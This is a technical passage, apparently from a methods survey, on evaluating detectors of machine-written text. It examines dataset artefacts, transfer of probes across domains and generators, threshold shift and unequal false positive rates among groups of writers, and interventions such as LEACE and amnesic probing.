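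The same idea works for a complete probe. If human texts that end in a full stop consistently get higher machine scores than other human texts, their writers face more false accusations. The builder should still check with edited texts, because people who punctuate carefully may also write more formally.

### An audit of peer reviews

Dugan and colleagues' results on PRDB, the collection of conference reviews, show that a near-perfect score can be hard to interpret. The table gives the share of machine-written reviews that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 1%. The first four are existing detectors that the researchers did not train on these reviews.

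| Detector | Trained on PRDB | GPT-4o reviews | Llama 3.1 70B reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | No | 10.6% | 85.4% |
| SpecDetect | No | 29.4% | 80.9% |
| Binoculars | No | 34.5% | 99.1% |
| ReMoDetect | No | 89.6% | 98.5% |
| Linguistic counts | Yes | 100% | 99.7% |
| Published SAE features | Yes | 100% | 100% |

All the classifiers trained on PRDB were nearly perfect, even the one using linguistic counts, which did much worse on the COLING texts. The PRDB reviews must be much easier to classify than those texts. The Llama reviews seem to be easy even without training on the dataset. Training made a much bigger difference for the GPT-4o reviews, so the classifiers learned something specific to these reviews. It could be a flaw in the dataset or the way GPT-4o writes reviews. We can't tell which from the linguistic counts, because they include function words and parts of speech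 as well as punctuation.

The most influential features offer some clues. These come from the version of the classifier with a fine-tuned reader model.

| Description of the feature | Human reviews | Machine reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold Markdown headings | 11 | 54,293 |
| Opening square brackets in lists or strings | 7 | 22,541 |
| Review feedback or decisions | 229 | 96,612 |
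| The word "potential" | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| "Seem" or "seems" used to express an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| Closing bracket followed by a full stop | 45,779 | 30 |

The counts for the colon feature refer to GPT-4o reviews. Another feature was active in 96,612 of these reviews, so the data included at least that many, and the colon feature was active in at most 56% of them. By the formula for yes-or-no properties, its presence alone gives an AUC of at most 0.78, so the near-perfect scores must rely on other cues as well.

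The researchers had already tried to weaken formatting cues by giving every section of every review, human or machine, a bold heading. But the headings they added have no colons. The colons probably come from headings that GPT-4o wrote itself, so a closely related cue remained.

The feature described as "review feedback or decisions" was active in only 229 human reviews, although nearly every human review contains feedback. The description must be missing whatever distinguishes those 229 from the rest. An auditor who trusted it might accept the feature as relevant when the feature could be responding to another formatting quirk.

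### Is a formatting habit fair evidence?

Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that one could call such features spurious. They attribute this view to Kantamneni and colleagues, along with a recommendation to remove all formatting features. The February 2025 version of Kantamneni and colleagues' paper does call the difference in endings spurious, because it has nothing to do with the content of the texts. But it doesn't recommend removing all formatting features. (Dugan and colleagues cite the later conference version.)

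The closest thing in the February version is an experiment on three unrelated tasks. A language model ranked eight features by relevance, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. On altered test texts, this raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but the third task seemed to need all eight features. The researchers concluded that spurious cues were not the main reason their sparse probes did badly on altered texts.

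Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting quirk may be legitimate evidence if machine text shows it consistently across contexts. They would let the people who run a detector decide case by case. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* instead treats differences as spurious if they come from collecting or processing the texts, and as legitimate if they are real differences in style, although even stylistic differences can reverse in a new setting.

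A surface feature is better judged by its origin than by its relevance to content, because much of what identifies a writer, such as function words and sentence length, has little to do with content. GPT-4o's double line breaks come from the model, while the stray commas in human texts come from processing. The endings in the ChatGPT dataset may have both origins. ChatGPT may really finish most answers with a full stop, but the spaces probably come from processing, since people don't usually end their writing with one. To check, researchers could collect new human and machine texts and process both identically. Differences that come from the writers should remain, and those that come from the old processing should disappear.

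Whether a habit is acceptable also depends on what the researcher claims. A stable habit is useful to a detector if it remains in the texts that people will check. Bold headings may disappear when a reviewer pastes GPT-4o's answer into a plain text box, and they are easy to delete on purpose. A human reviewer who likes bold headings could also be falsely accused. The builder should therefore report error rates with and without the formatting. An accident of processing is useless even to a detector, because new texts won't contain it.

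A probe trained on PRDB might be a good detector of unedited GPT-4o reviews, but its near-perfect score is weak evidence that the reader model's activations carry information about the source beyond the surface of the text. The probe could be relying on formatting habits such as GPT-4o's use of colons. Even if those habits reliably identify GPT-4o, a program can count colons without a reader model. A high score on human and machine reviews matched for formatting would be better evidence.

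## Testing on new domains and new generators

A probe's builder can match human and machine texts only on properties that someone has thought to check. Testing the probe on texts from another domain, generator or dataset can also expose cues nobody has listed, because a quirk of one dataset is often missing or reversed in another. The test is convincing only if the new texts don't share the quirk, so the builder must choose carefully what to change between training and testing.

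### What to hold out

Suppose a benchmark has four domains and four generators. Someone building a detector can train it on one domain and test it on each of the others, which gives 12 pairs and shows which domains resemble each other. Training on three domains and testing on the fourth is closer to practice, since a builder would normally use all the labelled texts available. In both designs, the same generators wrote the training and test texts.

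A stricter test holds out a domain and a generator together. The builder trains on the nine combinations of the other three domains and the other three generators, then tests on the new domain with the new generator. The six combinations in which only the domain or only the generator is new should also stay out of training, but they make useful extra tests. If the AUC is 0.97 on familiar texts, 0.96 with a new generator, 0.85 in a new domain and 0.84 with both, the new domain accounts for nearly all of the drop.

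A held-out generator is not very new if the training texts include output from a closely related model. Pu and colleagues therefore hold out whole model families, and they design their detector to separate the traits of particular generators from more general signs of machine writing. Builders can also hold out prompts, for example with the benchmark by Xia and colleagues, which includes six prompting strategies. Xia and colleagues also try to explain poor transfer by linguistic differences between training and test conditions.

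The most demanding design uses a test set that a different team built. That team chose its own human texts, prompts and cleaning steps, so an accidental pattern from the first team's processing is unlikely to reappear. But so much changes at once that a drop in performance is hard to explain.

### Reading a transfer matrix

In *RepreGuard*, Chen and colleagues trained their detector on DetectRL texts from one generator at a time and tested it on texts from all four. The rows below are the training generators and the columns are the test generators. The figures are averages over five samples of the data.

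| Trained on | ChatGPT | Llama 2 | PaLM | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.887 | 0.850 |
| Llama 2 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.888 | 0.841 |
| PaLM | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.906 |
| Claude | 0.972 | 0.975 | 0.878 | 0.928 |

The 12 results for training on one generator and testing on another average 0.930, compared with 0.963 for the four results for training and testing on the same generator. The average drop is only 0.03, but results vary with the generator being tested. Those for ChatGPT and Llama 2 texts never fall below 0.97, while those for Claude texts fall as low as 0.841. Transfer also depends on the direction. Training on ChatGPT and testing on Claude gives 0.850, and the reverse gives 0.972.

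Row averages can mislead too. With the diagonal left out, the ChatGPT row averages 0.911 and the PaLM row 0.958, but part of this gap exists because the ChatGPT average excludes ChatGPT texts, which are easy. Comparing rows within a column is fairer. On Claude texts, training on PaLM still beats training on ChatGPT, by 0.906 to 0.850.

These scores can't all be AUCs, although the paper calls them that. After training on PaLM, the detector reportedly caught 99.4% of ChatGPT texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%, which implies an AUC of at least 0.993, but the paper gives 0.984. The scores for Binoculars, another detector in the comparison, are also suspicious. Binoculars uses the training texts only to set a threshold, which doesn't affect AUC, yet its score on ChatGPT texts ranges from 0.924 to 0.986 depending on the training generator.

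The figures therefore probably come from yes-or-no verdicts, so each would be the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. This would make the matrix a harder test than usual, because the threshold has to transfer as well as the direction.

### Transfer within one benchmark

Quaremba and colleagues trained their probes on one subset of a benchmark and tested them on the other three. They report the average for each test subset. On arXiv texts, the averaged probe had an AUC of 0.983 after training on other domains, compared with 0.911 for RoBERTa, the best of the four other detectors they tested. On Wikipedia paragraph extension, the AUCs were 0.809 for the probe and 0.737 for RoBERTa. The probe outperformed the other detectors on all 16 subsets.

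The next table averages the four subsets of each benchmark. "Familiar" means that the training and test texts came from the same subset.

| Benchmark | What is new | Probe, familiar | Probe, new | RoBERTa, familiar | RoBERTa, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | Domain | 1.000 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.853 |
| MultiSocial | Language | 0.939 | 0.895 | 0.860 | 0.764 |
| RAID | Generator | 0.988 | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.947 |
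| TSM-Bench | Editing task | 0.947 | 0.892 | 0.854 | 0.788 |

The probe lost much less performance than RoBERTa on new domains and languages, but a similar amount on new generators and editing tasks. Its lead of 0.10 on new editing tasks was only slightly larger than its lead of 0.09 on familiar ones. These results are therefore good evidence that the probe is the better detector, but the evidence that it also transfers better comes mainly from DetectRL and MultiSocial.

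The score for paragraph extension fell most, from 0.942 to 0.809. Only this task joins human and machine passages, and a probe trained without such mixed texts may not have learned which signs of machine writing remain in them.

The joined probe, which fits one set of weights to all layers at once, was nearly as good as the averaged probe on familiar texts but transferred less well. After training on other languages, it had an AUC of 0.804 on Chinese texts, compared with 0.870 for the averaged probe. Quaremba and colleagues report that the joined probe failed to transfer from Russian to Chinese. They attribute its weaker result on news to overfitting to formal writing.

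Validating on familiar texts can also lead a builder to choose the wrong layer. In Llama-3-8B, the AUC on familiar texts levelled off at about layer 5, but on new texts it kept rising until about layer 10, then dropped in the final layers. If every layer looks equally good on familiar validation texts, the builder is choosing almost at random and may pick a layer that transfers badly. Validation texts from a domain that appears in neither the training nor the test set would be a better guide.

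### A shared direction or a shared pipeline?

Quaremba and colleagues reason, correctly, that a probe should transfer if it has found real signs of machine writing and not artefacts of a dataset. But an artefact present in every subset will also transfer. One team assembled all of DetectRL, so if the team's processing left the same trace in every domain, a probe trained on Reddit posts could use that trace to classify arXiv abstracts.

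The peer reviews in PRDB show how this can happen. Dugan and colleagues trained a classifier on simple linguistic counts from human and GPT-4o reviews. It separated human reviews from those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an AUC of 0.997, and from those by Gemini 1.5 Pro with an AUC of 0.991. Such counts did much worse on COLING texts, so the PRDB reviews must share some easy cue across generators. That cue is either a habit of many models or a product of the prompts and the processing, and testing on a new generator can't show which.

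DetectRL seems to contain easy cues too. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva's surface classifier counts features such as dashes, bold type and favourite words. Its AUC was 0.88 to 0.91 on DetectRL, compared with 0.76 to 0.82 on MIRAGE, a benchmark of generated, polished and rewritten texts.

To explain why their probes transfer, Quaremba and colleagues compared the probe directions from all 16 subsets at layer 16. They measured the cosine between each pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions were very similar within a benchmark and moderately similar across benchmarks.

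A simple model helps to interpret this pattern. Write the direction learned on a subset as

w = g + b + s,

where g is common to all machine text, b is common to one benchmark and s is specific to the subset. If the parts are perpendicular to each other, and the b and s parts are unrelated across benchmarks and subsets, then

cosine within a benchmark = (‖g‖² + ‖b‖²) / ‖w‖²,

cosine across benchmarks = ‖g‖² / ‖w‖².

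If the three squared lengths are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the cosine is 0.7 within a benchmark and 0.3 across benchmarks, and b makes up most of what two subsets of one benchmark share. A shared pipeline could account for all of b, but so could real properties of the texts, since everything in TSM-Bench comes from Wikipedia and everything in MultiSocial comes from social media. The similarity across benchmarks is harder to explain by a shared pipeline, although different teams may process texts in similar ways, for instance by scraping human texts from web pages and taking machine texts directly from a model.

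It is also unclear how large a cosine must be to be meaningful. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016, so 0.3 would be far above chance. But activations vary mostly along a few directions, and probes fitted to those directions may be similar whatever their labels. A better baseline would be to train probes for other labels, such as topic, on the same texts. If their directions were as similar across benchmarks as the source directions are, the similarity would have little to do with who wrote the texts. When each dataset has its own PCA, the builder must convert the weights back to the original coordinates before comparing them.

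The cosine between two probe directions also does not determine how well a probe transfers. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.32. They rank the texts in a new domain identically if the second entry of the activation is the same for every text, but they can rank them very differently if that entry varies widely.

Quaremba and colleagues interpret transfer more cautiously in their limitations section than in their main results. They write that successful transfer does not establish a universal direction for machine text, because activations contain many possible confounders. They call for more work on whether such directions are causal and stable across models and datasets. The evidence supports this more cautious interpretation. It shows that directions learned from different benchmarks have something in common, but not that the common part makes the probes so accurate.

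A direct test would use two collections of human and machine abstracts from arXiv, built by different teams with the same generator. If a probe transferred worse between these two collections than between arXiv and Reddit within one benchmark, the way a collection was built would matter more than its domain.

### Tests on separately built datasets

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva did part of this. They trained SV-Detect on the 800 pairs of human and GPT-3.5 texts used for MIRAGE. GPT-3.5 had polished the human text in 500 pairs, rewritten it in 150, and written its own text in the other 150. They then tested the detector on DetectRL, where its AUC was above 0.93 in every domain, above 0.86 for every generator and above 0.90 for every kind of attack.

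When they trained on DetectRL itself, the familiar results were all 0.998 or higher. Much of the signal therefore carries over to a benchmark built by another team, though not all of the near-perfect performance does. The pipeline may not explain the whole difference, because the training set was also small, came from one generator and consisted mostly of edited texts. In other respects the test was easier than it looks, because the training texts and DetectRL both include GPT-3.5 outputs and XSum news articles.

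The same paper also shows that the method used to find a direction matters more for transfer than for familiar texts. Across DetectRL's domains, logistic regression gave the highest average AUC over all transfer pairs and the highest worst-pair AUC. Directions from the difference of means or PCA were often close to chance on the worst pair. A likely reason is that a difference of means picks up topic, which logistic regression can learn to cancel. The reader model also mattered, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base transferring better overall than the larger GPT-Neo-2.7B.

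Dugan and colleagues ran the largest comparison of a frozen reader with a fine-tuned one. They trained on the COLING training set and tested on the development texts, which come from the same sources as the training texts, and on the contest's final test. True positive rates are measured at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Detector | AUC, development | AUC, final test | True positive rate, development | True positive rate, final test |
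|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B | 0.998 | 0.856 | 98.9% | 53.2% |
| Fine-tuned model with SAEs | 0.995 | 0.831 | 98.1% | 47.8% |
| Frozen model, published SAEs | 0.971 | 0.942 | 84.0% | 81.8% |
| Frozen model, SAEs trained further | 0.978 | 0.959 | 86.8% | 89.1% |
| Linguistic counts | 0.819 | 0.777 | 36.2% | 33.6% |
| Binoculars, not trained on COLING | 0.758 | 0.867 | 56.0% | 59.9% |

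The fine-tuned detector was the best on development texts, but on the final test even Binoculars had a slightly higher AUC. The probes on the frozen model hardly declined. They differ from the fine-tuned detector in that their reader model was never fine-tuned on the COLING labels. Sparse features can't explain this result, because a sparse probe on the fine-tuned model did as badly as the fine-tuned model itself. Dugan and colleagues also found that individual features of the fine-tuned model were much more predictive than those of the frozen model on familiar texts, but no more predictive on new ones.

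The frozen model's small drop may overstate how well it transfers. Binoculars and three other detectors that had no training on COLING texts scored higher on the final test than on the development texts, with AUC gains of 0.03 to 0.15. The final test is therefore probably easier, at least for detectors of that type, which could hide some of the probes' loss in performance. To measure that loss, the researchers would have to train a probe on texts like those in the final test and see how much better it did than the original probes.

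The final test is not entirely new either, because arXiv, Wikipedia and question-answering texts occur in both the training and test data, as Dugan and colleagues acknowledge. The frozen model's advantage also varies a good deal. On RAID without its altered texts, the best probe had an AUC of 0.953 and the fine-tuned detector 0.936, a gap of 0.02, compared with 0.10 on the final test.

### Topical features in a probe that transfers

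The probes on the frozen model transferred much better than the fine-tuned detector, which is puzzling given their features. Many of the features that count most towards "machine" concern subjects or formats, such as web-development frameworks, database code, celebrity news and how-to guides. Those that count towards "human" include Chinese punctuation, placeholders for web links, restaurant service and the wiki TV Tropes. Dugan and colleagues suggest that probes on frozen models may depend more on domain shortcuts than on style.

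The way the researchers rank the features probably explains part of this. They list the features with the largest average effect on the score, and that average seems to cover only the texts in which a feature is active, since Chinese punctuation could hardly top the human list for a set of English texts otherwise. A feature can therefore rank high while affecting very few texts. Around 100 weighted features are active in a typical text, so a few topical ones need not determine the result.

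SAE features also have the advantage of being zero when their pattern is absent. If the probe has learned that software licences are usually machine-written, this has no effect on the score of a student essay, because the licence feature is zero there. Ordinary activation entries don't go to zero in this way, so a change of subject can push the score in either direction.

Topical features hurt accuracy when a subject reappears with the opposite label. For example, a person's text about web development could get a high machine score because the training data happened to contain many machine texts on that subject. There is some sign of this problem in the results of Dugan and colleagues. When they restricted the probe with published SAEs to features that had reliable descriptions, its AUC fell from 0.952 on development texts to 0.882 on the final test, a much larger drop than for the unrestricted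 probe. Features for specific subjects and formats may be easier to describe than broad features of style, in which case the restriction would make the probe depend more on subject and format. A builder could check this by removing the topical features, retraining, and repeating the transfer test.

### Why the threshold may not transfer

An AUC for a new domain compares the texts of that domain only with each other, so it can stay high even when a threshold chosen on other data becomes useless.

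Suppose that in domain A the scores of human texts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of machine texts a bell curve with mean 2 and the same spread. The AUC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false positive rate of 5%. If every score in domain B is higher by δ, the AUC there is still 0.92, but

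false positive rate in B = 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ).

| Shift δ | AUC in B | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 26% |
| 0 | 0.92 | 5% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 13% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 26% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 99% |

With a shift of 2, the human texts in B score exactly as the machine texts in A did, and the probe wrongly flags 64% of them as machine-written. If a paper reported only the AUC, the transfer would look perfect. Pooling the two domains before calculating the AUC reveals the problem. With domains of equal size, the pooled AUC is 0.84, because a machine text from A no longer tends to outscore a human text from B.

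A new domain can cause such a shift by adding the same vector c to every activation, for instance because its texts are more formal. Every score of a linear probe with weights w then changes by w · c. Quaremba and colleagues plotted the centres of the human and machine activations for each DetectRL domain and found that the lines joining each pair were roughly parallel, with Reddit differing most from the other domains. Parallel lines help a probe keep its AUC on a new domain, but the domains may still need different thresholds.

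Their results for RepreGuard may contain an example. All 16 of its familiar scores are multiples of 0.002, which is the step size of an accuracy on 500 texts. An AUC from 250 human and 250 machine texts can change in steps more than 100 times smaller. So these scores, too, are probably based on verdicts at a fixed threshold, although the paper lists them as AUCs. On arXiv texts, the score fell from 0.896 to 0.533 when the training texts came from other domains. RepreGuard's direction may have failed in the new domain, or only its threshold. In either case, comparing these scores with the probes' AUCs is unfair.

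A true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate, as in the COLING table, doesn't show whether a threshold works in a new domain if the researchers choose it again for each test set. To test that, they would have to fix the threshold on the training domains and report both error rates in the new one. Quaremba and colleagues checked whether their probes' scores were well calibrated, meaning that they could be read as probabilities. The calibration error was 0.010 or less, but they measured it on DetectRL subsets where the probes make almost no mistakes, so it is weak evidence of good calibration in a harder or less familiar domain.

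A shifted threshold is fairly easy to repair using only human texts from the new domain. The builder sets the threshold so that 5% of these texts score above it. In the example with a shift of 2, the new threshold would be 3.645, and the probe would again catch 64% of machine texts. With 200 human texts, the true false positive rate would typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of 5%. As with the guarantee in *Steer-to-Detect*, this works only if the texts used to set the threshold resemble those the detector will score later.

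Collecting unlabelled texts from the new domain and subtracting their average activation is riskier. If the new domain has a larger share of machine texts than the old one, part of the difference between the two averages is the signal the probe uses, and subtracting it would lower the scores of both human and machine texts.

### False positives among particular writers

A group of human writers can be a new domain too. Suppose that nine-tenths of the writers in a school have scores centred on 0, and one-tenth have scores centred on 1 because they write more formally. The school sets a threshold that flags 5% of all human essays. The false positive rate is then about 3% for the majority and 20% for the minority, a difference that the school can't see from the overall rate. The minority receive about 40% of the false accusations.

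The features that Dugan and colleagues list suggest who might be in such a minority. In their COLING classifier, contractions like "don't" count towards "human", while academic vocabulary, the words "such as" and phrases like "in conclusion" count towards "machine". Many students learn to avoid contractions and to announce their conclusions, especially for exams in a second language. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva warn that detectors may disadvantage people whose style differs from the training texts, but don't measure how often this happens.

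The COLING contest offers only indirect evidence. The organisers' detector, which isn't a probe, scored 63.4% on the IELTS essays by non-native speakers. If that figure is an accuracy, it doesn't show how often the detector flagged human essays as machine-written. Since 53.9% of the texts were machine-written, the detector could have missed 68% of the machine essays and flagged none of the human ones, or caught every machine essay and flagged 79% of the human ones.

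The studies of linear and sparse probes discussed here appear not to report false positive rates for separate groups of writers. Quaremba and colleagues come closest by reporting results for each language, but an AUC for Chinese posts doesn't show how many Chinese writers a threshold set on English posts would flag.

Comparing false positive rates between native and non-native speakers requires only human texts. The builder fixes the threshold, scores essays that both groups wrote in answer to the same questions, and compares the share of each group's essays that score above it. If possible, the essays should date from before chatbots became common, so that any flagged essay is certain to be an error. Each group needs enough essays for a precise estimate. If the probe flags five essays out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 2% to 11%, which is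 too wide to show that the two groups have similar rates.

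## Interventions: does the direction carry and drive the signal?

A linear probe can read a direction that the reader model ignores. Suppose the next layer multiplies an activation x by a matrix W, and the probe direction v satisfies Wv = 0. Then

W(x + cv) = Wx

for any number c. If every later layer ignores v in the same way, the probe's score can change from "human" to "machine" without affecting the model's output.

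A model may hold such unused information as a by-product. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Ravichander and colleagues in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require. A source direction could similarly be a by-product of features for formality or punctuation. To find out, researchers have to intervene and observe the effect, and the conclusion depends on what they change.

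| What the researcher changes | What the researcher measures | What an effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| The text | The probe's score | The probe responds to the edited property |
| The activations given to the probe | The verdict of the old probe or a new one | Which parts of the activation a probe can use |
| The activations while the reader model runs | The model's output | Later layers respond to the change |

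Only the last row concerns the model's behaviour, but papers call the other rows "causal" too. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) copies the activations of selected neurons from machine texts into human texts from the same domain, and vice versa. It then counts how often this changes the probe's classification, and compares that with the result of swapping the same number of random neurons. This can show which neurons the probe relies on, but not whether BERT uses them to predict words.

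### Rewriting the text

Dugan and colleagues had Gemini rewrite texts to remove one SAE feature at a time. This experiment also tests whether their sparse classifiers respond to the properties named in the feature descriptions. The team used 500 human and 500 machine texts from each of two collections, COLING and the peer reviews in PRDB, and randomly picked up to 50 active features per text.

For each feature, they calculated the average change in the classifier's log-odds from setting the feature to zero and the average change from rewriting. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two averages across features. The ranges below cover the three versions of the classifier. In the last two rows, 1.0 is a feature's average activation.

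| | COLING | Peer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, all features | 0.36–0.54 | 0.69–0.76 |
| Rank correlation, reliably described features | 0.41–0.62 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Change in the targeted feature | 0.25–0.63 | 0.41–0.74 |
| Average change in each other active feature | 0.12–0.27 | 0.07–0.19 |

The peer-review results are good evidence that the classifier responds to roughly the properties in the descriptions. In one version of the classifier, the correlation also rose from 0.78 for features with the lowest description scores to 0.87 for those with the highest.

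On COLING, side effects make the results harder to interpret. With published SAEs and described features, a rewrite changed the targeted feature by 0.38 and each other active feature by 0.12 on average. If 100 other features are active, their changes add up to 12, about 30 times the intended change. Many of these changes will have little weight or cancel out, but the rewrite still alters much more than the target. In one case, setting a feature for full stops and apostrophes to zero lowered the machine log-odds by 0.37, but rewriting the text to remove it raised them by 0.12. The rewrite hardly changed the feature (0.01), so the rise must have come from other edits.

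Gemini's own style may be one source of such changes. For five of the six features that the researchers targeted most often in this version, rewriting raised the average machine score, although setting the feature to zero had lowered it for three of those five. The researchers don't report a control in which Gemini makes a similar number of edits without a target feature. This would show how much of the change comes simply from having a language model rewrite the text.

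### Removing the direction and training a new probe

Removing a direction from saved activations avoids these side effects on the text. For a direction v of length 1, the formula is

x′ = x − (x · v)v.

The formula guarantees that the old probe now gives every text the same score, so the informative test is to train a new probe on x′.

If the builder standardised the activations before training the probe, the weights need converting before using them in the formula. *Refit the Probe* divides each weight by the standard deviation of its activation entry. Otherwise, the formula removes a different direction from the one the probe used. For example, weights of (1, 1) on standardised entries become (1, 0.1) if the original entries have standard deviations of 1 and 10.

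The six texts used earlier to compare probe directions show why a new probe is needed. The difference between the group means was (1, 0), but the direction (1, −1)/√2 separated the groups perfectly.

| Text | Activation | After removing (1, −1)/√2 | After removing (1, 0) | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Human B | (2, 3) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) |
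| Human C | (4, 5) | (4.5, 4.5) | (0, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Machine D | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Machine E | (4, 3) | (3.5, 3.5) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Machine F | (6, 5) | (5.5, 5.5) | (0, 5) | (5, 5) |

After the builder removes the perfect probe's direction, the machine texts still score higher on average, and a new probe reaches an AUC of 0.67. If the builder instead removes the difference of means, a new probe does no better than chance, even though that direction is much worse for classification.

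To remove leftover information, the builder can use iterative nullspace projection, which means training a probe, removing its direction, and repeating both steps on what remains until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label. In the example, the second probe would use the diagonal, and removing that too would put all six texts at (0, 0), erasing the topic along with the source information.

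The last column uses a method introduced in *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. The method rests on a theorem: no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if, and only if, all classes have the same mean activation. This holds for any convex loss, including that of logistic regression. LEACE makes the means equal while moving the activations as little as possible. With two labels and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, its formula simplifies to

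x′ = x − δ · [w · (x − μ)] / (w · δ), with δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where μ is the mean of all texts and Σ their covariance matrix. The vector w measures how machine-like a text is, and the formula then moves the text along δ by the matching amount. In the example, w points along (1, −1) and δ along (1, 0). Each text moves by a distance of 1, each machine text lands on a human text, and the differences in topic remain. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that plain projection gives the same result as LEACE when activations have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Real activations don't meet these conditions.

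LEACE also does little damage on real data. After it was used to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Human and machine texts can still be told apart when their mean scores are equal. Suppose three human texts score −1, −1 and 2, and three machine texts all score 0. Both means are 0, yet the machine text scores higher in six of the nine human-machine pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the theorem concerns loss, not ranking. A non-linear probe could separate these texts completely by checking whether the score is exactly 0. The means may also be equal overall but differ within each domain, for instance if machine texts score higher in news and lower in recipes. *Erasing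 the Wrong Thing* therefore also considers a stricter constraint that applies within each part of a task. A builder can check for remaining differences by training new linear and non-linear probes in each domain and testing them on held-out texts.

If a new probe succeeds after the removal, the activations still carry source information outside the removed direction. The model could be using that information, so an unchanged output in a later test would not be evidence that the model doesn't use source information. If no new probe succeeds, the removal has probably worked at that layer, but this doesn't show whether the model was using the information.

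### Removing information while the model runs

Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses certain linguistic properties by removing them from its final activations with iterative projection, then passing the results to its word-prediction layer. They call this amnesic probing. If BERT relies on a property there, its predictions should get worse without it. Removing any directions can make predictions worse, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

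BERT's activations have 768 entries, and it predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. The words were visible in the input.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words correct, property removed | Words correct, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
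| Basic parts of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could easily find phrase boundaries (guessing the more common label gives about 59% accuracy), but removing this information slightly improved word prediction, so the probe's accuracy was a poor guide to what the final layer used. In the first row, word prediction collapsed after grammatical relations were removed. This is weak evidence that BERT uses them, because the procedure left only 30 of the 768 dimensions and random removal did nearly as much damage.

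Even the result for phrase boundaries depends on the task. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, removing the information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. A source direction could likewise be irrelevant to one output and matter slightly for another.

Removing a random direction doesn't control for other properties that correlate with the removed one. Elazar and colleagues therefore gave BERT the true labels back as extra input and retrained its word-prediction layer. Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3% with basic parts of speech, but only to 73.8% with grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had evidently destroyed other information too. Adding labels to unaltered activations also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. This control would suit source probes because their directions may also encode formality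 or topic. If adding the single label "human" or "machine" didn't restore accuracy, the removal had probably taken out more than the source.

*LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment to compare its method with the earlier one, iterative projection. Iterative projection removed 360 dimensions and still left some information that a linear classifier could use, while LEACE removed only 17. The damage was greatest at layer 6 with iterative projection but at layer 11 with LEACE, so the earlier method could have pointed to the wrong layer.

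Later layers can also restore information that a researcher removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about basic parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. This is a particular problem for source probes that use the last token, because if the researcher changes only that token's activation, later attention modules can bring source information back from earlier tokens. The researcher has to remove the information from all tokens and probably from all layers.

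*LEACE* describes a procedure for this called concept scrubbing. The researcher fits LEACE at the first layer, applies it, runs the altered activations through the next layer, and fits LEACE again there. In Meta's LLaMA-7B, scrubbing part-of-speech information raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random removal left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

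The random control is easy to beat because activations vary mostly along a few directions. A random direction usually carries little of that variation, so removing it does little harm, whatever the model uses. *Refit the Probe* therefore compares the probe direction with 200 random directions whose variance is within 20% of its own. Removing the probe direction did more damage than removing any of them, but the target was still readable afterwards. The model's output can therefore depend on a direction that holds only part of the information.

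An intervention is more convincing when it changes only the predicted behaviour, because general damage to the model is then an unlikely explanation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a model decides where to break lines of text. Removing the part of the activation that tracks the number of characters had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also replaced the average activation for one character count with the average for another, and this changed where the model broke the line.

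### Does steering show use of the source?

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction while it writes. To interpret their SAE features, Kuznetsov and colleagues changed each activation x to

x′ = x + λA_max d,

where d is the feature's direction, A_max is its highest activation in a reference dataset, and λ is the strength. They used 14 strengths from −4 to 4 and asked GPT-4o to describe how the texts changed.

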